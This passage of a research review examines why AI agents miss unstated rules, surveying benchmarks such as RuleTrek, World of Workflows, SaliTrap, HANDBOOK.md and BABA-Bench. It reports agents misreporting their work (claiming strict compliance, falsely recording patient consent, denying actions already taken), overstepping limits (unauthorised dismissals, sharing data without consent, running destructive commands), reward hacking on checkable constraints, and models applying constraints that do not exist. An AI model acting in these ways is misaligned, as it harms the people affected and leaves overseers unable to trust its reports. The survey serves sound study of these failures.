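It also matters whether the facts are in the prompt or the model has to recall them from training. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models, without written reasoning, on chains of facts from Wikidata, an online database. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron followed at least 94% of chains of up to three facts when the prompt contained the facts, even with 16 decoy chains mixed in. When they had to recall the facts instead, they followed only 37% to 64% of two-fact chains and at most 12%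 of four-fact chains, although they knew every fact separately. The freezer story combines the two cases, since only the fault is in the context.

Detkov and colleagues also tested something closer to a fan. They gave the three models a random network as a list of connections and asked about the points around a starting point. The models could name one direct neighbour 99% to 100% of the time and list all of them 71% to 100% of the time. For points two connections away, they could name one only 9% to 40% of the time and list all of them at most 12% of the time. A fan at the end of even a short chain was therefore very hard for models that couldn't write down the steps.

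A model can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat guessing on a two-hop question about birth years, even though the whole problem was only seven short sentences long. These models had only general training on text, and much less of it than leading models get, which may explain why they did so much worse than the models in ImplicitHop.

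### Ripple effects

Research on editing models' knowledge deals with a related problem. If a country elects a new president, the answer to "Who is the president's spouse?" changes too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) calls such further changes ripple effects and introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edited model makes them. A simple method, stating the new fact in the prompt without changing the model's parameters, did best.

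*ChainEdit* (2025) still described logical generalisation, in which a model has to combine an edited fact with what it already knows, as the hardest kind of ripple effect. The freezer message is a similar kind of edit. Until the technician wrote it, the agent had no reason to doubt that the March samples were usable, and the message changes the answer to any question that depends on them. The agent receives the new fact in its context, which was the method that worked best on RippleEdits. But a benchmark includes a question about each ripple effect it tests, whereas nobody asks the agent whether the samples should still be in the analysis.

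### What written reasoning changes

Most current agents can reason in writing before they act, which removes much of the difficulty with layers. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name is in its context. The next forward pass starts from the first layer, so the model can use the name to look up his wife, whichever layers store that fact. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, the models that had scored at chance answered well when they wrote out the steps.

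Written reasoning also helps with realistic tasks. When GPT-5.2 had all the necessary documents in τ-Knowledge, it completed 15.7% of the tasks without reasoning and 32.7% with a high level of reasoning. With reasoning, it still failed about two thirds of the tasks, so the limits of a single forward pass can't be the main cause of those failures.

A more basic problem is that reasoning has to start from a question. "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" specifies both hops, so the model only has to carry them out. The shipment request doesn't specify any, so a model could reason for pages about the courier's deadline, the customs form and the label on the box without considering whether the samples are fit to send. If it did consider that question, it would need only a few steps to find the answer.

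This suggests that long chains are not the agent's main difficulty in the freezer story. NoLiMa's two-hop questions support this, because models answered them well in short texts. GPT-4o also used many of the implicit cues in Locomo-Plus once T-Mem had selected them. Models can usually make a single short inference when the clue is in front of them and there is a reason to use it. The case for the third explanation is stronger when a task involves many rules that affect one another.

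### RuleTrek: finding rules and applying them

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RuleTrek*, separate finding the rules from reasoning with them. Their benchmark, from October 2026, has 240 tasks in six fields, including tax, procurement and game rules. Each task comes with rule documents and with files about a case, such as salary records or a log of events. Agents worked on three versions of every task:

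- Identification: find the rules that apply and how they depend on one another, without answering the question.
- Deduction: answer the question with the right rules and their dependencies supplied.
- End to end: answer the question using only the original documents.

The rules are explicit in the documents, but the question doesn't indicate which ones apply. The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the 11 models.

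| Model | Identification | Deduction | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 62.5 | 60.4 | 55.3 |
| Grok-4.7 | 61.9 | 56.1 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 59.2 | 56.4 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 52.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 33.4 | 35.3 | 27.0 |

Identification scores measure the quality of a list of rules, while in the other two versions a wrong answer scores zero however good the reasoning was, so the identification scores can't be compared with the others. Deduction and end-to-end scores are comparable, and supplying the right rules raised the 11 models' scores by only 2.7 to 10.1 points. GPT-6.1-Sol gained 5.1 points and was still almost 40 points short of a perfect score. This is some of the best evidence that agents have trouble applying rules as well as finding them.

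The deduction version isn't a pure test of inference, however, because the agent still has to collect the facts of the case from several files. The error analysis also complicates this explanation. The researchers sorted GPT-6.1-Sol's end-to-end failures by the first decisive mistake, and in 54.9% of them that mistake was choosing the wrong set of rules despite having the relevant evidence.

Supplying the right rules recovered only 5 of the 45 missing points, far fewer than it should have if choosing the wrong rules were the only problem in those cases. Many of these runs would probably have failed later anyway. The category also includes overlooking an exception or a dependency between rules, which is partly a failure of inference.

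Two of the published runs show how a model can find a rule but fail to work out its consequences. In a game scenario, a character has a protective ward that prevents one fatal blow and then disappears. Qwen3.8-Flash found this rule but treated the ward as still active after the first blow, so it got the character's later injuries and treatment wrong. GPT-6.1-Sol removed the ward at the right moment and solved the task.

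In a tax case, Qwen3.8-Flash overlooked a rule that combines short-term losses with long-term gains. It used a loss of $5,000 instead of a gain of $30,000, and calculated a tax of $16,564 instead of $15,644. When the researchers supplied the rules, it got the right answer in six steps instead of failing after 15. The model failed the tax case only because it was missing the rule, whereas in the game the model had the rule but didn't work out its consequences.

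#### Do more rules make the task harder?

The average end-to-end score fell from 76.5 for tasks with at most three rules to 23.6 for tasks with at least 14. It also fell from 62.3 to 26.4 as the longest chain of dependent rules grew from at most one link to at least five. The first drop is close to what we would expect if an agent had an independent 90% chance of getting each rule right, since it would then succeed 73% of the time with three rules and 23% with 14.

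The match is probably a coincidence, because the scores depend heavily on the field. Tax tasks have about 12 rules on average, which would give a success rate of 28%, but GPT-6.1-Sol scored 85.9 on them. Procurement tasks have about nine rules, and it scored 26.9, so the number of rules alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is. Models' training data may include so much material about tax that they can handle the way its rules fit together.

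### World of Workflows: consequences the agent can't see

In business software, one action can set off a chain of automatic changes. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this in ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage equipment, staff accounts and support requests. In the main example, an agent must assign two devices to an employee who has just enough security clearance for both. The first device puts the employee over a limit of three devices, which triggers a workflow that lowers their clearance by one level. A second workflow then takes away any device that requires the old level. The employee's clearance is now too low for the second device, so assigning it breaks a rule. The agent is told only that each assignment succeeded.

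The benchmark includes 50 tasks like this, averaging 13 steps. The table shows how often agents completed the task and how often they did so without breaking a rule. In the oracle condition, agents also received a log of every change in the database.

| Model | Completed | Completed with no rule broken | Completed, with log | Completed with no rule broken, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
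| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Most of the failures without the log are weak evidence about inference. The agents knew the rules, but nobody had told them about the workflows, so a person in the same position would also have missed the drop in clearance. The results with the log are stronger evidence because the agent could see the clearance fall. Every model did better with the log, but even Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in almost half of the tasks it completed.

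The instructions may explain some of this, because they required the agents to follow the task's order of steps closely, even when a step was about to cause a violation. But the researchers also told the agents to report tasks that were impossible under the rules, and no model correctly identified any of these tasks.

In a separate test, models read a finished sequence of actions and had to identify which rule it broke and which action was responsible. They were right in 70% to 80% of cases when the sequence broke one rule and the log was available, but in only 24% to 42% on the full set, which includes sequences that break several rules. Difficulty with combined consequences could explain the drop, but so could length, because the sequences with several violations were about twice as long, at 109,000 tokens on average. Gupta and colleagues suggest that attention may have weakened over that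 length, which would support the second explanation.

### τ-Knowledge: rules that affect one another

The bank in τ-Knowledge has 698 documents about its products and procedures, and an average task requires 18.6 of them. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and get a higher credit limit. Bank policy is to reject any request for a higher limit while a dispute is open. The agent therefore has to settle the dispute first, although neither the customer nor the policy mentions an order. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

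In another task, the customer wants the savings account with the highest interest. Some documents advertise a bonus rate for combining an account with a certain credit card, and many agents recommended that combination, but a different account paid more without any bonus. To find it, an agent had to compare the total interest on each option.

These examples fit the third explanation well, but they are a minority of the failures. A language model sorted the unsuccessful runs and attributed about 14.5% to products that affect one another and 5% to an unstated order of steps. About 23% involved inefficient searching or unjustified assumptions about an unclear request. The tasks also require 9.5 tool calls on average, and a single wrong call can spoil the result. So an agent that has all the right documents can still fail for reasons other than faulty inference.

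Shi and colleagues also put the bank's entire collection, about 195,000 tokens, into the context of three models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did best, each completing about 12% of the tasks, compared with about 33% when they received only the necessary documents. The tasks required the same inferences in both conditions, and the models had every document they needed, so the inferences alone can't explain the drop of about 20 points.

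## Fourth explanation: training habits and salient details outweigh the rule

A model can have all the information it needs in its context, be capable of the inference, and still do what usually works. According to the fourth explanation, the laboratory agent would correctly answer, if asked, that thawed samples are unusable. It ships them anyway because a request to prepare a shipment normally ends in a shipment, and because the details that stand out, such as the date and the courier's deadline, all concern shipping.

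### The car-wash question

The car-wash question is a good test because it removes the difficulties of search and length and requires only one inference, that a car wash can't clean a car that is still at home.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 42 of the 53 wrongly chose walking. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never. The usual reasons given for the wrong answer were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

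Some replies included the relevant knowledge but still gave the wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but then chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a similar question from 0% to 85% by having it set out the situation and the task before answering, without giving it any new facts.

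A model can give the right answer without taking the car into account. On the single attempt, two Perplexity models chose driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. One of them, Sonar, gave the same argument in all ten later attempts but recommended walking each time.

Some people also get this question wrong. When 10,000 people answered it online, 71.5% correctly chose driving. Some of the others may have clicked without thinking, but a habit of walking short distances could mislead people as well.

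### How distance competes with the need to bring the car

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues measured the strength of this habit in seven models whose parameters anyone can download. They gave each model the question, added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A positive score means the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". A score of 2.2, for example, means "walk" is about nine times as likely.

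When the car wash was 100 metres away, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. These six did little better when the user wanted to fill the tank at a nearby petrol station or replace a flat tyre at a nearby tyre shop. Across all three situations, they were right on 9 of 108 prompts. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in every phrasing of the car-wash question, with an average score of −2.4.

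The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in 14 steps. As a control, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, a model would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance, and its score would stay below zero in a roughly flat line. If the need to bring the car were just one more consideration, the car-wash score would follow the coffee-shop score, lowered by a fairly constant amount δ:

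s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) − δ

Here d is the distance. All seven models showed this parallel pattern, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves. The last column of the table gives the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred to drive to the car wash.

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average δ | Drives to the car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
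| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | 7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 2.5 | 10 m |

Every model was less inclined to walk to the car wash than to the coffee shop, so the purpose of the trip had some influence. In six models, the preference for walking short distances outweighed that influence. GPT-OSS-120B had almost the same δ as Qwen3.5-27B, and it got the question right only because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

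A flat line is a demanding standard. Someone who fully understood the need to bring the car might still be surer about driving 5 kilometres than 50 metres, because the longer trip gives them a second reason to drive. Six models' wrong answers at short distances are better evidence of failure. In similar tests about carrying a large purchase home, or using a cheaper shop that couldn't do the job, the curves also ran roughly parallel to their controls, but the unstated requirement had a larger effect and most models chose correctly at every distance or price. The models seem to weigh the considerations in much the same way in each case, and the requirement sometimes has enough weight to decide the answer.

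Li and colleagues also changed parts of the car-wash question. Blanking out the distance, making it vaguer or changing it to 100 kilometres moved every model towards driving. Similar changes to the goal usually had a smaller effect, and not always in the same direction. In the six models that answered wrongly, changing the distance to 100 kilometres had 9 to 38 times as much effect as changing the goal to buying a coffee. But 100 kilometres is an extreme change, and with vaguer wording the ratio ranged from about 1 to 19. These ratios therefore give only a rough idea of what the models relied on.

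The scores also don't reliably predict how a model will answer when it can write more than one word. GPT-OSS-120B passed this test but chose driving in only one of Wunderlich's ten attempts.

### When the rule doesn't apply

Li and colleagues wrote 142 questions with an unstated constraint and gave them to 14 models to see how common the problem is. The models averaged 61.5% on questions where some object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question, and 82% to 93% on the other kinds of constraint.

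In 19 scenarios, the researchers also varied how strongly the misleading detail suggested the wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one, although the constraint was the same. This fits the fourth explanation, but it doesn't show that models noticed the constraint more often. If the car wash is two miles away, a model may choose to drive because of the distance, without noticing that the car has to be there.

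A stricter test, CORE-100, uses 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp a person can carry. The edit removes the constraint and reverses the right answer. The table shows how often models chose the action the constraint would require, first when it applied and then when it didn't.

| | Constraint applies | Constraint doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
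| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

All ten models in the study applied a constraint that didn't exist more often than they missed a real one. This complicates the fourth explanation, because models that always followed the salient detail would mostly miss real constraints. The models also seem to default to caution.

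The models still made the car-wash mistake. When an object had to be at the destination, they chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of constraint. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

### Noticing the problem and carrying on

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* introduces the term "salience bias" for the tendency to focus on details that stand out, especially numbers, and overlook something the task depends on. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that can't work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that make it look like an ordinary planning problem.

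The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and refused to plan around it in 54.8% of cases. Eight models did so less than 30% of the time, and the average fell as the researchers added more numbers. The researchers had kept revising the requests until a strong model failed on them, so these figures are a poor guide to how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

Some replies mentioned the problem and then answered as if it didn't exist. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of all items. The paper also reports that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a problem, but that calculation leaves out every case where it recognised the problem and refused. Including those cases lowers the figure to about 56% for GLM-5.1, and from 53.1% to about 17% for Claude Opus 4.7. So noticing a problem helped much more than the original figures suggest, especially in the best model.

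To test whether the models had the necessary knowledge, the researchers took replies in which four of them had noticed the problem but complied, and asked those models about the impossible step on its own, without the surrounding task. More than 90% of each model's new replies were correct. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models had already shown the knowledge in their first replies. The test also left out replies that never mentioned a problem, which were a large share of the failures for some models.

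*BrainBench* covers a wider range of misleading habits, with 100 questions in 20 categories. One question asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google a solution or phone the provider. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%, while GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The models averaged only 40% on questions with a hidden physical requirement, and GPT-4o got all of those questions wrong.

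Questions about exponential growth, by contrast, averaged 95%. The paper suggests that models may have seen many classic examples, such as the puzzle about lily pads that double every day. If so, familiarity helps when the usual answer is right and hurts when it is wrong, as the fourth explanation predicts. But each category has only five questions, so a few odd ones could account for the differences between categories. BrainBench also has no formal human baseline, and the car-wash survey suggests that people wouldn't get everything right.

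### Chess with different consequences

Atomic chess can pit a familiar habit against a new rule. The pieces move as usual, but a capture causes an explosion that destroys the capturing piece and others next to it. Taking an undefended pawn with the queen is often a good move in ordinary chess, but in atomic chess the player loses the queen.

Co and Konuganti, in *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, collected 200 positions where the best ordinary move is a serious mistake under atomic rules. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on each position under ordinary and atomic rules and measured how much the chosen move lowered the player's estimated chance of winning. The average loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under atomic rules, even though the prompt stated the new rule in full.

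In some of the models' written reasoning, an agent works out that a move is bad under the atomic rule and then plays it anyway. Co and Konuganti call this unpropagated refutation. Better search or a longer chain of inferences wouldn't help, because the agent has already reached the right conclusion.

Lack of practice could explain part of the difference. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), models played ordinary chess worse as positions became less familiar. In the least familiar positions, at least 70% of the GPT models' moves were illegal. Co and Konuganti used the same positions for both sets of rules, so unfamiliar positions alone can't explain their result. But models have surely seen much less atomic chess than ordinary chess.

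A follow-up comparison in Co and Konuganti's *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* makes a general lack of skill less likely as the whole explanation. The difference showed only when the researchers selected positions where habit and rule conflict. If the models were simply bad at atomic chess, they should have done worse in ordinary selections of positions too. Removing the rule from the prompt also made their play much worse, so the models did use the rule, but not enough.

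Agents that run computer commands show a similar gap between knowledge and action. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models often recognise the danger when asked about a command that deletes everything on a computer. When acting as agents, they may overlook such a risk or run the command themselves.

These results support the claim that habits can outweigh knowledge, but the atomic rule is explicit. They suggest that the laboratory agent might ship the samples even if the request said not to ship anything that had thawed.

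### What training rewards

Most of the next-token predictions that a language model learns from depend on nearby words. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much preceding text a model needs to predict the next token confidently. In passages of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough 75% to 80% of the time.

The researchers argue that this biases models towards nearby text. To support this, they identified predictions that needed more context and raised the probability of words that the distant text made more likely. The models then answered questions about long documents better. Such a bias would matter for the laboratory agent because nearly every word on the shipping form follows from the request and the form itself. The freezer message affects only whether the agent should fill in the form at all.

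The 75% to 80% figure probably overstates how often a short context is enough to predict the next token. Vakilian and colleagues counted only tokens that three small models predicted correctly with the full text, which excluded cases where a model missed a distant clue. Even if only a fifth of predictions need distant text, a model still sees an enormous number of them in training. Short-context dominance can explain a preference for nearby words, but it doesn't show that models have no chance to learn long connections.

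One specific cause of these habits is how models are trained to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several replies to a request, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. A few lines of code can check that a file name contains today's date, but no general program can check that an agent noticed everything relevant in weeks of messages.

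Published training methods reflect this difference. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training recipe in which instructions with several constraints focus on requirements that rules can check, such as length limits, templates and keywords. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) also uses a language model to judge style and coherence, but its instructions still state those requirements.

Training can reward unstated rules. A developer can put the rule in the scoring program and leave it out of the request, much as TiGanEval does in its tests. Checking whether an agent stopped a shipment is as easy as checking a file name. It is harder to invent many realistic situations and work out what each one requires.

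*ImpRIF* (2026) shows one way to do this. It represents unstated constraints as graphs of reasoning steps that a program can check, and rewards models for following the steps. After training, the models did better on several tests of complex instructions. Most of the constraints came from a prepared collection of facts, so it is unclear how well the method would work for less orderly workplace rules.

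### An audit of what an agent followed

In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) provide evidence from real conversations that agents follow checkable rules better. They analysed 17,930 messages from two studies in which people discussed their careers with an agent running GPT-4o. The prompt in the second study included instructions to keep replies to one or two sentences, avoid being overly agreeable and ask gently challenging questions.

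The agent kept to the length limit in 72% of its replies and followed the scripted ending in 98% of sessions. But it praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its replies, or roughly a third excluding brief remarks such as "Great", and challenged them in only 1.2%. The rate of challenges was 1.1% in the first study, where the prompt hadn't asked for them, so the instruction to challenge people appears to have made no difference.

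Nepal and colleagues suggest that training and benchmarks reward behaviour that a program can score. The data only partly fit this explanation. The first prompt also required the agent to ask one question at a time, which is easy to check, yet the agent asked for several answers at once in about 40% of its replies. The prompt required the agent to get at least 15 responses per session, but only 7% of sessions reached that number.

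The praise may instead come from training on people's judgements of which reply is better, since people may prefer replies that agree with them. That would still be a trained habit outweighing a rule, but it wouldn't depend on whether a program can check the rule. All these rules were explicit, so the audit can't show that the same training makes agents miss implicit ones.

### Does training on checkable rules do harm?

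Experiments that change the reward come closer to testing the cause. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Tülu model by rewarding it for meeting checkable constraints. Its score on IFBench, which tests new constraints of this kind, rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of replies, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

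The researchers illustrate the conflict with a request for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. Many models focus on writing a useful recipe, while models trained with these rewards tend to prioritize the ban on repeated words. A person would understand without being told that the recipe should still be usable, but the scoring program doesn't check for that.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, explain the problem with Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and reply y:

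log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) + constant

The first term on the right concerns whether the reply meets the constraints, and the second concerns how likely the reply would be if the user had made the request without them. A program that checks constraints scores only the first term.

Yoon and colleagues trained small models in five setups. Rewarding only the checkable constraints raised the average share of constraints the models met from 27.0% to 44.9%, but lowered the quality of their answers from 4.51 to 2.96 on a scale from 1 to 10. Leading models can fail in a similar way. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a detailed explanation when it received only the request. When the instruction also required exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which met the constraint but was nearly useless.

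This harm can be avoided. Yoon and colleagues had the original model write one reply with the constraints and one without. During training, they gave a small bonus to replies whose likelihood, given the request alone, fell between the likelihoods of those two. They gave no bonus above that range, because models could otherwise raise the likelihood by repeating phrases. With this change, the models met 34.6% of constraints and their average answer quality was 4.59, slightly higher than before training. *VerIF* (2025) combines code with a language-model judge, and removing the judge lowered the score on a broader test of constraints from 72 to 59. Checking only what code can verify may therefore also make models worse at following other stated requirements.

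There is little direct evidence about implicit rules. These experiments measure answer quality or compliance with stated constraints, not whether a model becomes worse at inferring what a user left out. A more direct experiment would train copies of the same model with different rewards and then give them TiGanEval's partial instructions. If rewarding checkable constraints causes the failure, the performance of the copy trained that way should drop more than the others' when instructions omit requirements, even if all the copies perform equally well when instructions state every requirement.

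## Fifth explanation: being unstated is not what makes a rule fail

According to this explanation, agents lose track of any rule that is far from the request and conflicts with the obvious way to carry it out, whether or not anyone wrote the rule down. It predicts that the agent would have shipped the March samples even if page 40 of the laboratory's handbook had said "Never ship samples that have thawed". The evidence for this view is that agents often break written rules and that the best agents can follow unstated ones.

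### Company handbooks

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks at ten fictional companies, in fields such as insurance, logistics and medical billing. Each company has a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The requests are short and ordinary, such as dealing with the day's unread emails according to the handbook. Every task has its own version of a handbook, with different thresholds and people in charge, so an agent can't rely on a policy it remembers from training.

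A program checks each result against an average of 12.7 criteria, and 28% of all criteria concern things the agent must not do. In one task, the agent has to add three exit interviews to a calendar with 283 events. It fails unless the calendar ends up with exactly 286 events.

Claude Fable 5, the best model in the July 2026 paper, met every criterion in 36.2% of its attempts. Newer models do better. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 52.3% of attempts at the handbook tasks, according to a leaderboard that accompanies *DAYJOB*, another Surge AI benchmark.

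These pass rates make agents look worse at following rules than they are. An agent that had a 92% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would meet all of them on only about 35% of tasks averaging 12.7 criteria. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed criterion, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate rose from 21.9% to about 46%. But the missed criterion was often the one that mattered most, such as an approval or an instruction to put a case on hold.

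The failed runs are better evidence for the sceptic than the pass rates. One personnel task has an explicit handbook rule that only two named people can authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who is not one of them emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every run the researchers examined. It revoked the employee's access, requested final pay and announced the departure to colleagues. In one of these runs, it made the right check by looking for written authorisation from the two people, but it found none and went ahead anyway.

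In a finance task, any expense above $5,000 needed a manager's approval. A junior analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8 found the approval and looked up who had posted it. In its reasoning, it then confused the analyst with the company's financial controller and cleared the expense.

Another handbook said the agent could ask an insurer to approve a treatment only with laboratory results no more than six months old. The result on file was one day too old, and its date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the file, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Nearly every failed run in the benchmark ended with a confident report of this kind.

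Some agents also state a rule correctly just after breaking it. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested banking agents that had a written manual. The agents usually followed it, but 287 of 3,120 episodes contained a violation. In 26.1% of those 287, two language-model judges agreed that the agent denied an action it had already taken. Typically, the agent processed a credit withdrawal after the permitted period, and when the customer then asked for an exception, it replied that the period had expired.

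### Prohibitions in long conversations

A model can also become less likely to follow a rule as a conversation goes on. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with 12 models. At the second turn of a conversation about a software fault, the model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something in every reply, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the fault, and a program checked the report against the rules.

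In the best-known result, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while its compliance with the required actions stayed at 100%. These figures cover only one model and one prohibition. Gamage recorded results for individual rules in four of the 12 models. The table shows these four models' compliance at turn 5 and turn 25 in ordinary conversations without added text.

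| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% | 100% → 100% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
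| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit marker | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% | 100% → 100% |

The models followed most of the prohibitions reliably, and Gemma 4 31B rarely broke any rule. The models didn't always perform required actions. Qwen 3.5 left out the audit marker more than half the time, and Nemotron performed required actions more reliably late in the conversation than early on.

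For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a report broke at least one rule. GPT-4o-mini did so in every trial, even at turn 5, so a longer conversation couldn't have made its score worse. Claude Sonnet 4's rate varied between 10% and 40%.

Models may keep including the incident number because they can copy it from their own earlier replies. A reply without bullet points offers nothing similar to copy, while one stray list may make another more likely. The ban on bullet points also conflicts with models' strong tendency to use lists in long reports, which would fit the fourth explanation.

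Gamage attributes most of the decline to diluted attention but acknowledges that copying may play a part. The evidence for dilution is mixed. Adding about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions lowered Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points from 73% to 50% at turn 5. At turn 16, however, compliance was higher with the extra text (43%) than without it (33%). Neutral filler of similar length produced 38% of the tool descriptions' effect in a second model and none of it in a third. The content of the added text therefore seems to matter more than its length.

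The study is relevant because many implicit rules are also prohibitions, including the one against shipping thawed samples. If agents stop following prohibitions more easily than requirements to act, that could explain some failures that seem to happen because a rule is unstated. But Gamage tested only formatting rules, and agents also miss unstated rules that require an action, such as centring the balance on a shared pair of AirPods.

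### Consent rules

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests whether agents follow a rule they have just looked up. The agents act as patient advocates, who help people get care by dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers, in 47 simulated cases based on real ones. A program checks each action as the agent takes it, including whether the patient has given permission.

The 14 models reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a procedural rule in 28% of those runs. Most of the permission violations concerned patient consent, and the most common was sharing a patient's information without it. Successful runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those that didn't, so the agents weren't taking shortcuts to save effort.

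Agents could open a playbook that explains when they need consent, and they did so in 76% of runs. On average across nine models, agents still committed a permission violation in 29% of the runs in which they had read the playbook, compared with 39% of the runs in which they had not. Even this difference may not be due to the playbook, because the agents chose whether to read it. The scaffold kept the playbook in context once an agent opened it, so agents that had read the rule still had it available when they broke it.

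In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter, and Claude Opus 5 got the patient's permission to contact their primary care office. Later it booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic the patient's date of birth and insurance number, and wrote that the patient had consented. The patient had never authorised the clinic. The agent took the need for consent into account, but it didn't infer that a new clinic required new consent.

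This is a failure to apply a written rule, so it supports the sceptic. It also supports the third explanation, because the playbook contains only general procedures and the agent had to infer what they meant for this clinic. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a complete sequence of steps that obeyed every rule, the models' success rates rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%. The sequence also told the agents whom to contact and in what order, so clearer rules about consent can't explain all of the improvement.

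### Learning a rule from a video

In ICLWorld, the best agents do about as well when they have to work out a rule from a video demonstration as when they get it in text. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 81.8% of the 110 computer tasks with either format, and GPT-6 Astra completed 75.5% with text and 77.3% with video. If agents needed a rule to be put into words, these two should have done much worse with video. The four weaker models did better with text, by an average of 6.1 points.

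An agent could succeed by copying the actions in a video without understanding the rule. To check for this, Liu and colleagues tested agents on 13 ICLWorld tasks, both in the exact situation from the video and with new data. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both completed all 13 in the original situation. With new data, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12 and GPT-6 Astra completed 11. The weaker models' average success rate fell from 84.6% to 46.2%, so copying accounted for much of their success. The two best agents also did about as well when the researchers moved tasks to an unfamiliar application with a different layout.

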